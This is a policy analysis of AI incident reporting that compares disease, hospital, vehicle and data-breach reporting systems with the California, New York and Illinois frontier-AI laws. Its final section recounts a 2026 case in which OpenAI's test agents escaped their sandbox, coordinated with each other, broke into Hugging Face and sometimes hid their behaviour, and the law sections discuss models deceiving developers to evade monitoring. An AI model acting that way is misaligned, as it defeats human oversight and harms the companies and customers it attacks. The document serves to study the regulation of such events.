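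*Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* (Kugeler, Earley and colleagues) reports that the national count of Lyme disease cases rose by 68.5%, from an average of 37,118 to 62,551. It attributes the rise mainly to the new method rather than to more disease. Massachusetts and New York accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. In the rest of the country, the count rose by about 25%.

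The simpler definition interrupted the national trend data, because the new figures can't be compared in detail with the old ones. Each record also contained less information. Health departments knew when the illness began in 68% of the earlier cases but in only 5% of those from 2022. States where the disease is uncommon still have to collect clinical information, so the country now uses two methods.

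The trade-off should be easier for AI incidents. A state that receives a handful of reports a year can investigate each one, and it would lose more than it gained by reducing them to a few fields. States would face the same problem as in Lyme disease reporting if they began to collect frequent, minor events such as near misses.

### Cases that never reach the state

National disease counts are comparable without being complete. An estimated 476,000 Americans a year receive a Lyme diagnosis, several times the improved 2022 count.

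*Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) measured how many cases went unreported. It identified patients at eight large health care systems whose diagnostic codes indicated a reportable disease, then looked for them in the state's records. For 49 of the 53 diseases, the state had received fewer than half of the cases. Individual health systems reported between about 2% and about 30% of their cases.

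Those percentages are too low for some diseases because hospital codes contain mistakes. The codes included nine cases of smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. A check of medical records found that only 29% of patients with a tuberculosis code had the disease. If the state's records were accurate, hospitals reported about 24% of real tuberculosis cases, rather than the 7% calculated from the codes.

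The differences in reporting between diseases are more useful than the overall rate. Hospitals reported about 45% of salmonella infections, which a laboratory can confirm with one test, but only 3% of toxic shock cases, which a doctor must recognise from at least four symptoms. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues conclude that simple definitions based on laboratory results improve reporting. Such definitions also let the laboratory report a case that the doctor forgets to report.

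A review of hepatitis A studies, *Underreporting of hepatitis A in non-endemic countries*, found reporting rates from 4% to 97%. Rates were highest where laboratories sent results automatically or where particular staff were responsible for reporting. The evidence for dedicated staff is mixed, since the North Carolina study found that designating people to report made no difference. The evidence for automatic reporting is more convincing, partly because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to file or deciding whether filing is in their interest.

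SB 53's test for deception depends on the developer's judgement, so it resembles the definition of toxic shock more than that of salmonella. An unauthorised connection to an outside computer would be much easier to detect automatically than deception.

### Hospitals that didn't recognise harm

Many states require hospitals to report serious harm to patients, but no national system combines the reports. To check how much harm was being reported to the state systems, the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) started from patients' medical records instead of hospitals' reports.

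For HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012), physicians reviewed the records of 780 randomly selected Medicare patients who had been in hospital in October 2008. They found 293 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, some serious and others temporary. HHS OIG then compared each event with the state's rules and asked for any report the hospital had filed. The results can be grouped by the stage at which each event dropped out of the reporting process.

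| Outcome | Share of harmful events |
|---|---|
| The state had no reporting system | 40% |
| The state had a system but didn't require a report of this event | 49% |
| The state required a report but the hospital didn't file one | 11% |
| The hospital reported the event to the state | 1% |

State rules covered about 12% of the events (95% confidence interval from 8% to 17%), so even with perfect compliance, the states would have received no reports of about 88% of them.

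Broader rules alone would not have solved the problem. Pennsylvania required reports of all harmful events regardless of severity, and 21 of the 35 reportable events in the sample occurred there. Hospitals there reported three of the 21: an allergic reaction, a fall and a pressure sore. Hospitals in the other eight states with reportable events reported none of their 14. Six of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death.

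HHS OIG concludes that hospitals mostly failed to identify reportable events, and they don't seem to have hidden most of the unreported ones from the states. Of the 32 events that hospitals failed to report, 31 were also missing from their own incident systems. In many cases staff had treated the patient for the problem but regarded it as a complication, not a reportable event. The absence of an internal record doesn't rule out that someone recognised an event and chose not to write it down.

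A later study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), looked only at events that hospitals had already recorded internally. It found 94 such events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had to report 15 of them to a state or federal system, and they reported five. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the later one excluded events that the hospitals had missed.

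In the 2025 study, hospitals filed one of the eight reports that states required and four of the nine that a federal infection programme required. Two events fell under both sets of rules. The federal programme has standard definitions, a single recipient and financial penalties for hospitals that don't take part. The numbers of reports are too small to show that the federal programme works better, but they show that it doesn't ensure compliance. In one case, staff thought a patient had arrived with an infection, but the reviewers found that it had developed in the hospital more than three days after admission.

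The hospital systems failed even though many states used the same list of "serious reportable events" from the National Quality Forum, a private standards body. The list covered little of the harm, and hospitals often failed to recognise the events that states required them to report. A separate HHS OIG report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), found that staff often applied narrow definitions of harm.

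An AI developer could fail to report in the same way if its engineers fix a strange result without asking whether it meets the legal definition of an incident. A state would need to examine a sample of logs, as the physicians examined medical records, to find out how often that happened.

### Two registers for automated vehicles

California and the federal government each run a reporting system for automated vehicles. California has required companies testing these vehicles to report within ten days any collision that causes injury or property damage. It has also collected yearly counts of miles driven and of disengagements, in which the automated system gives up control or a test driver takes over for safety.

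The mileage lets California calculate a rate of disengagements, but that rate is a poor measure of safety. In 2018, Waymo reported one disengagement about every 11,000 miles, while Apple reported about one every mile. The gap partly reflected how readily each company's drivers took over and what each company counted as a disengagement. A company could improve its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which might make testing more dangerous.

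In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies across the country to report crashes. The companies use one electronic form, and the published data include a field that links different reports of the same crash, which solves a problem that still affects the breach registers. But the federal order doesn't collect mileage, so the data alone can't yield a crash rate. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their description of a crash as confidential business information, whereas California has posted the collision reports it receives.

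Using the same form didn't make the companies' figures comparable either. NHTSA's first release of data, in 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of the vehicles were Teslas. Tesla's cars can automatically send crash data to the company, while other carmakers often had to wait for a complaint or a news report to learn of a crash. Tesla also had many cars on the road using such systems, so its total is weak evidence of how safe they were compared with other companies' cars.

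In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and setting a $1,000 damage threshold for minor crashes of automated vehicles. It also stopped requiring reports of some driver-assistance crashes in which the only notable consequence was a tow. A later drop in the count could therefore reflect the new rules rather than fewer crashes. The states' breach laws had the same problem, but the federal change affected the whole country at once.

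Having two regulators proved useful in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of not showing it the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed the accusation. According to the suspension order, the department had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise later paid penalties over its federal reports.

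A single national form would not have prevented that omission, since Cruise left the dragging out of the federal form. A video that officials could compare with the company's account helped, as did contact between two agencies looking at the same crash.

### One European law and many regulators

European data breach notices are a test of whether a single legal text is enough to make reports from different countries combinable. Since May 2018, the EU's data protection law has required organisations to notify their national regulator of a breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The text is the same in every member state, but each state has its own regulator.

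The law firm DLA Piper counted 40,647 breach notifications in the Netherlands up to January 2020 and 1,886 in Italy, which has more than three times as many people. That is about 235 notifications per 100,000 people in the Netherlands and three in Italy. Dutch organisations may have held more data online and noticed more breaches, but it is hard to believe that breaches were more than 70 times as common there.

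Experience is probably part of the explanation. The Netherlands had introduced its own reporting duty in 2016, so Dutch companies and their regulator already had a routine. The law also leaves companies to judge whether a breach creates a risk, so a cautious lawyer in one country may report a misdirected email that a lawyer elsewhere would ignore.

The figures also weaken Bisogni and Asghari's suggestion that large fines and confidentiality help explain why Dutch companies report so much. Italian companies faced the same maximum fines under the same law but filed very few reports. Confidentiality and the threat of a fine may help, but they don't produce high reporting rates on their own.

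In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point through which organisations could file reports under several EU laws, which would make the reports easier to combine. It also proposed requiring organisations to notify data protection regulators only when a breach was likely to create a high risk, which would reduce the number of reports.

### What the better systems had in common

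The systems differ in five ways that seem to affect how useful their data are.

| | Infectious disease | Hospital harm | Automated vehicles (federal order) | European breach notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | yes, by vote | in some states | yes | same text, different judgements |
| Common form | twelve compulsory fields | no | yes | no |
| Central recipient | CDC | none for state reports | NHTSA | none |
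| Feedback to those who report | dashboard of errors | in most states with systems | public data | varies by country |
| Independent detection | laboratories | rare | vehicle data, police and news reports | limited |

Comparing four systems can't establish how much each feature matters, particularly since infectious disease reporting has all five features and began a century before the others. It also has federal money, which may explain why voluntary sharing has lasted. The details within each system are better evidence. The gap between Massachusetts and New Hampshire closed when the definition changed, while the central recipient stayed the same. The North Carolina and hepatitis A studies both support detection that doesn't depend on one person's judgement.

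Feedback alone seems to achieve less. In 2008, 25 states and the District of Columbia had hospital reporting systems, and HHS OIG found that 18 of these 26 jurisdictions gave hospitals safety information drawn from the reports. Hospitals still reported almost none of the events in the sample. The warnings may have been useful despite drawing on so few reports, but they evidently didn't persuade hospitals to send many more.

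A central recipient also creates a risk, because its work can be interrupted. The Independent's *Nearly half of CDC databases aren’t being updated* describes an audit that found unexplained pauses in 38 of the 82 databases that CDC normally updated monthly. The audit covered CDC's databases in general, so it isn't evidence that the notifiable-disease system stopped. Scientific American's *A ‘shadow CDC’ is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data* reports that some of the databases have since resumed. States Newsroom's *Shutdown leaves gaps in states’ health data, possibly endangering lives* (2025) reported that states had to rely on their own resources to spot outbreaks during the federal shutdown that began in October 2025. They could do so because they collect disease reports first and send copies to CDC. An AI incident reporting system in which states kept the original reports would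 have the same protection.

California and New York already share a definition of a critical safety incident, which is part of what combining their data requires. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they also define catastrophic risk identically. But identical definitions can produce very different reporting, as they did in Europe, if two offices give companies different advice about borderline cases. The states would need a way to settle such cases together. CSTE's votes are a reasonable model, and a vote among only three states would take little time.

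A common form should also be manageable. It could require the developer, the model, the type of event, the dates the incident began and was discovered, and an incident number that the company uses in every state to prevent double counting. It could also require an estimate of how much people had used the model, which would supply the denominator that NHTSA's data lack.

Independent detection will be harder to arrange. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal through which members of the public, as well as developers, can submit confidential reports, but outsiders can report only what they notice. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for reporting throughout the chain of companies that deploy AI, noting that a developer that releases a model for download can't easily see what happens to it. With such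 reporting, a cloud provider or a business running the model could act somewhat like the laboratory that reports an infection when the doctor doesn't.

Matias and Zhang also want states to make reporting easier, because they think New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid it. That would help with routine events, but for a serious incident, the time spent on a form is trivial compared with a lawsuit.

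### Sharing New York's reports through a financial platform

The AI laws have no equivalent of the CDC. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a partial substitute, in which New York would share confidential AI safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Using a financial platform makes some sense because the office that will receive New York's reports is part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

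New York appears to have the power to send the reports. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance publisher's summary of the act, the office may transmit critical incident reports to "other governmental entities at its discretion". The same power covers summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

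Those summaries may be the more valuable part. Narayan stresses that the most serious risks can emerge before a model is released, because companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In the Hugging Face break-in, most of the agents were instances of an unreleased OpenAI research model. They were supposed to be isolated from each other but found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet.

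That example also shows a weakness in relying on incident reports. If Arnold and Llerena are right that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in, even a perfect sharing system might have had no report to share. The summaries don't depend on an incident, since California's law calls for one every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. If eight large developers each filed quarterly, officials would receive 32 summaries a year, enough to notice when one company's assessment was much less detailed than the others'.

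New York could plausibly share its reports "without new legislation", as the title says, but it is less certain that a national exchange could operate on those terms. The act allows the office to share reports but doesn't require it to, so a new superintendent could stop. California's law lists the recipients to which Cal OES may send incident reports, and the list doesn't clearly include other states' agencies. If California can't contribute, New York would send it reports without receiving any in return.

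New York's confidentiality protection for a report doesn't automatically apply in another state, where a public-records law or a court might require officials to release it. Developers that expect their reports to be released will put less in them. The states would need agreements on who may read a report and how to handle requests for it, and some might have to change their laws before they could promise confidentiality.

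Financial regulators built the platform to supervise financial companies, but in many states the officials most interested in AI incidents will work for an attorney general, a technology office or an emergency agency such as Cal OES. They would need permission to use the platform, or a banking department would have to pass the reports on. State and local governments already exchange information about cyber threats through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, in which Cal OES offers California's public bodies free enrolment. It seems better suited than the platform to a warning about an AI agent that breaks into computers, though not to a confidential assessment of a company's unreleased model.

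The exchange would add few new incidents for California and Illinois, because the same large developers must also report to them. It would let officials compare what a company told each state, much as contact between agencies revealed that California was missing information about the Cruise crash. The other 47 states would gain more because they have no comparable reports. They could warn hospitals or utilities that use the affected model.

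New York could start combining data on a small scale when its law takes effect in 2027. Its office could add an incident number to its form, ask California and Illinois to use the same number, and share a short summary while keeping the full report. CDC can count diseases nationally with twelve compulsory fields, but those fields rarely explain how a patient became infected. Officials would still need the developer to explain what caused an AI incident.

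## What the California, New York and Illinois AI laws require

Long passages of the New York and Illinois AI laws match California's word for word. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and the rewritten version followed in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California currently has a reporting duty in force.

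All three laws cover frontier developers, and the computing threshold counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which includes any widely available model. It also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do AI research.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

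The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
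- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same list. Only deception is reportable before anyone has suffered harm.

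The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the list further. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute to it in one of three ways. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

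| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| An agent escapes its developer's control and injures one person | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody gets hurt | No, because theft counts only if it results in death or injury |
| An agent escapes its developer's control and does $400 million of damage | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the damage is below $1 billion |
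| Criminals direct a model step by step in a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably not, because humans were overseeing the attack |
| A model's wrong medical advice kills 60 people | Probably not, because bad advice isn't one of the three ways |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitors during ordinary work | Only if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk |
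| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke deception | No |

The most surprising omission is the theft of a model's weights when no one has yet been hurt. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and by the time anyone is hurt it will be too late for a warning to help. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition that also covers thefts that cause only property damage. A developer's safety staff may therefore be responsible for an event that counts as a critical safety incident under one chapter but that the company doesn't have to report under another.

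New York gave up a broader definition of a reportable incident to match California's. An earlier RAISE bill on the New York State Senate website covered certain incidents, such as a model acting autonomously, that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The incident didn't have to injure anyone, and the model didn't have to deceive its developer. That definition would have required reports of more near misses, the kind of incident other industries learn from. The shared definition makes the states' reports easier to compare, but probably means there will be fewer of them.

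### What a report must contain

Each state must provide a form that asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Illinois's reporting duty lists only the first three, but its form must include the question about internal use. A developer could arguably comply with one sentence: "On 3 March, during internal use, a model concealed its actions from our monitors in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk."

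None of the three laws requires the developer to explain the cause of an incident, say how many people were affected, describe what it has done to prevent a repeat, or estimate how much people use the model. Texas requires a business that loses its customers' records to report more than this. In all three states, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to.

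The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That should deter a developer from inventing a harmless explanation, though it is less useful against a report that is accurate but vague.

New York can fix this without new legislation. Its office may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider requiring more information, including "post-critical safety incident information", so it could require a follow-up report on causes. SB 53 gives Cal OES no general rulemaking power, only the power to recognise equivalent federal rules. The Illinois bill, as the state Senate passed it, had no general rulemaking clause either. California and Illinois could still add questions to their forms, but a developer might reasonably treat those as optional.

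If New York does ask for causes, its form will no longer match the others, but the difference would be useful. The same developers report to all three states, so one state can get an answer for every incident by adding a good question to its form, as long as the four common fields stay the same.

### How the reporting rules differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
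| Recipient | Cal OES | office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| General power to require more information | no | yes | none in the Senate's bill |
| Who else may see incident reports | legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | other governmental entities | legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
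| Can federal rules replace state reporting? | yes, if Cal OES recognises them | yes, but the state still gets copies | yes, if they also require outside audits |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | from 2028 |
| First annual summary | from January 2027 | from January 2028 | by January 2029 |

New York's shorter deadline was a late change. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, but City & State New York (2025) reported that legislative leaders persuaded her to accept 72 hours and the "reasonable belief" standard. It said California's law requires a report only once an incident has definitely occurred.

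This difference can affect the number of reports as well as their timing. Suppose a developer's engineers find on 3 March that a model seems to have disabled a monitor, and they have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that it did so deceptively. The developer must report this to New York and Illinois by 6 March. If its investigation confirms the deception on 2 April, it must report to California by 17 April. If the investigation instead finds that the monitor crashed, the developer need not report to California, but New York and Illinois already have a report of an incident that never happened, and no one has a duty to withdraw it. The totals in New York and Illinois should therefore be at least as high as California's, even when every developer obeys the law.

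The reasonable-belief standard also makes it harder to avoid reporting by leaving an investigation unfinished. Once a developer has the facts, it can't wait for a final conclusion before reporting. But the reporting provisions don't require it to look for those facts.

All three laws require the developer to report an incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority can be a police force, so the most urgent reports may not go first to the office that compiles the statistics.

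### Penalties and enforcement

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold and has $400 million in revenue must report, but faces no civil penalty if it doesn't. Even for a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue. The Illinois figures in the table come from the Senate's version of the bill.

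One advantage of overlapping laws is that their penalties add up. A large developer that hid one incident from all three states could owe $3 million for a first offence. Under the better rule from the earlier discussion of incentives, a company that puts its chance of being caught at 10% would report if reporting cost less than about $333,000, compared with $111,000 if only California could fine it. Filing the same short form three times should cost little more than filing it once.

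Only the attorney general can seek these penalties in each state, so enforcement depends heavily on whether that office has people who understand AI. New York has started to hire them. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened an online portal on 10 November, initially for large developers to register before the law takes effect (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

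Large developers will pay proportionate shares of the cost of running the New York and Illinois programmes. SB 53 has no such charge, so Cal OES has to find the money elsewhere. New York and Illinois must also publish lists of the large developers that have registered, which will show how many companies could have reported an incident. That number is a rough denominator for incident rates, though a poor substitute for figures on use.

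### Confidentiality and federal rules

All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from their public-records laws. New York's exemption also covers reports that its office passes to another government body, but it applies only to New York's own records law.

California and Illinois are more restrictive about sharing. Their lists of documents that officials may share include incident reports but not summaries of internal risk. The Illinois act refers to "appropriate State agencies", where the capitalized "State" appears to mean Illinois. Narayan's proposed exchange would therefore depend mostly on New York. However, all three states may send incident reports to the federal government. A federal office could combine the reports without any change to state law, if it were willing and could keep them confidential.

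The states have also prepared for a federal reporting rule. In California, a developer that follows a recognised federal rule complies with the state's reporting section, even if the federal rule doesn't require any report to California. Cal OES could then receive fewer reports without any drop in incidents. New York's codified section, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), avoids this problem by requiring a developer that uses the federal route to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time.

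Illinois is stricter than California and New York about when compliance with a federal rule can replace compliance with its act. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the federal rule must match the state's requirements on incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits. A federal rule that satisfied California and New York might therefore leave the Illinois duty in place.

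### Duties that don't depend on an incident

Because the bar for reporting an incident is so high, most of what developers write under these laws will concern risks, not incidents. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics, including how they set danger thresholds, secure unreleased models and identify critical safety incidents. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, which gives its attorney general a better argument against a vague framework.

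Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. For smaller developers, this contains little more than the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in the technical documents they already publish with their models.

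Illinois requires the large developers' summaries to be machine-readable, which will save researchers some data entry. But none of the laws prescribes a common test, so one company could report the share of dangerous requests that its model refused while another reports how much its model helped novices in a laboratory, and those results wouldn't be comparable.

Transparency reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others. Summaries of the risk from internal use help cover models that are not released, and are due quarterly by default. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to it. Each state requires a summary of "any assessment", so what officials receive depends on how often and how carefully the developer assesses its own models.

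### Illinois's outside audits

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the mandatory third-party audit is one of the law's main additions to the common template. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

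Laube and Böhme showed with their model why audits matter, but the Illinois audit isn't clearly the kind they had in mind. It tests compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-risk summaries, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor can still check whether the developer follows its framework's process for identifying incidents, and may come across an unreported one, but nothing explicitly requires the auditor to search the logs for incidents.

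The drafters may have meant the audits to cover incident reporting as well. The act lists what a federal rule needs before it can replace the state's, including audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least equivalent to those that Illinois requires. That comparison makes sense only if the Illinois audits cover such reporting. State guidance could settle the question before the first audits in 2028.

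California and Illinois also protect safety staff who disclose a serious danger or a violation, and require large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee in California can report a substantial danger to the attorney general before it causes harm, so these reports may include events that the company needn't report. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of these reports. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

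### Counting one incident three times

Unlike data breach filings, AI incident reports will come from a few companies, which will report the same event to every state with a reporting law, under the same definition of an incident. Each state will publish only "anonymized and aggregated" information about the reports it receives.

Suppose California, New York and Illinois each publish a summary that lists two incidents. If the developers reported both incidents to all three states, there were two. If each state heard about different incidents, there were six. Any number in between is also possible. More generally, if the states list *a*, *b* and *c* incidents, the true number known to them lies between

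the largest of *a*, *b* and *c*, and *a* + *b* + *c*

The trend is even less certain. If each state lists three incidents the next year, up from two, all three states will have recorded a 50% rise, but the number of separate incidents could have fallen from six to three or risen from two to nine.

Choosing the lowest number assumes that developers obey the law, which is one of the things the data should help people check. The choice is still reasonable, because every developer should have reported to every state. If there were six separate incidents, developers would have failed to file 12 of the 18 required reports.

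Publishing the type of each incident would narrow the range a little. If California and Illinois each listed two cases of deception, and New York listed one case of deception and one injury from loss of control, there must have been at least three incidents, but there could still have been as many as six. To reduce the maximum, the states would have to match individual reports, either by comparing them privately or by using a common incident number.

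The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could match breach filings from different states because many of them named the company and gave a date. Outsiders won't be able to do the same with AI incidents if the summaries omit both. But a state that includes those details may reveal which of the few large developers had the incident.

The summaries also won't cover the same periods. Before the Illinois act was signed, the MS Law Group, a law firm, wrote that the act would take effect in January 2027, with most operational duties following by 2028. The section on incident reports sets no later start date, so Illinois's first summary, due by January 2029, could cover two years of incidents, while New York's January 2029 summary would cover about one.

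Even New York and California can put the same incident in different years, because each state's summary covers the incidents its office has reviewed since the last one. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2027, it must report it to New York by 23 December and to California by 4 January. New York could then include the incident in its January 2028 summary, and California could include it in its January 2029 summary. If there are usually two incidents a year, moving one into the next year changes the counts from two and two to one and three, which looks like a threefold rise.

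### A coordinated set or a growing patchwork

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a "common state-level regulatory model", which is clearly true of how they define an incident. A draft federal bill follows the same framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Hayden's *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, finds a growing consensus among state AI laws in general and rejects the Trump administration's description of them as a "patchwork".

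R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* takes the opposite view. It describes "several distinct patchworks", covering subjects such as algorithmic pricing as well as frontier models, and warns that states copy each other's mistakes. Free State Foundation (2026) counted 726 AI bills pending in the states or awaiting a governor's signature in March 2026, on subjects ranging from safety testing to price discrimination.

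Much of this disagreement arises because people are counting different laws. A company that uses AI to set prices, screen job applicants and run a chatbot may well face a patchwork of state rules, but a frontier developer that has to report a critical safety incident faces three versions of the same duty. Counting bills on algorithmic pricing therefore does little to show whether incident reports will be comparable.

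*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares several state bills on frontier AI with foreign rules. It finds consensus on the broad outlines but continuing disagreement over definitions and scope. Those details determine which incidents a state counts, so a patchwork could still emerge if states pass their differing bills unchanged.

The three existing laws could also diverge, as the breach laws did. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's and Illinois's annual reports must include any recommended amendments. These regular reviews are sensible because a threshold based on computing power will soon be outdated. But if California adopts a new threshold in 2027 and New York waits until 2029, some developers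 will have to report to only one of the two states in the meantime.

CSIS examined proposals including Michigan's House Bill 4668 and a Massachusetts bill, neither of which had become law when Illinois became the third state to act in July 2026. New Jersey's S 1802, pending in March, would require companies to test their AI systems for safety and report the results to the state. Officials could learn more about rare dangers from test results than from a year without a critical safety incident, but the state couldn't add those results to a count of incidents.

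More states will probably follow. The Illinois bill passed with almost unanimous support from both parties, and Fortune (2026) reported that similar legislation was likely to spread. R Street notes that some states are combining frontier rules with child-safety rules, partly to get around a presidential order against state AI laws. If one of these states required companies to report chatbots harming children in the same category as critical safety incidents, its count of reported incidents could be far higher than other states' for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

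Exact copies of California's law would avoid that problem but make the duplication worse. If ten states each listed two incidents, there could be anywhere from two to 20 distinct incidents. A fourth or fifth identical law would let another attorney general fine developers that fail to report, and perhaps add another office willing to ask what caused an incident. It would add few incidents that hadn't already been reported to the first three states.

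## What California's AI law produced in its first year

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state AI laws in force in 2026, so the direct evidence on how these laws work comes from one state over less than twelve months. Most of that evidence concerns one event in July, when OpenAI lost control of AI agents that then broke into another company. California concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the event.

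### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside researchers, describes tens of thousands of agents working on hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking real systems so that it could measure their full ability. Some of the agents found a way out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold information that would help them pass the test, and broke into its systems to get it.

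The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and could tell that an AI agent had carried them out. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face didn't know which model the agent ran on. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. A day earlier, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape, in which another unreleased model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site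 for sharing code.

On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had got into four accounts on other online services during the attack. Its staff told a security conference in early August that the agents had been exchanging messages, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in a technical report on 26 August that agents had also broken into the company's own systems and had sometimes tried to conceal their behaviour. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published findings from their own investigation the same day.

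### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, when OpenAI had published only its first account. They could quickly rule out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because the attack hadn't injured anyone and the damage was far below $1 billion.

That left deception, which counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and does so in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

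Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably satisfied the second part, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation is therefore overstated. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about the first part, since nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They considered the third part the hardest to satisfy.

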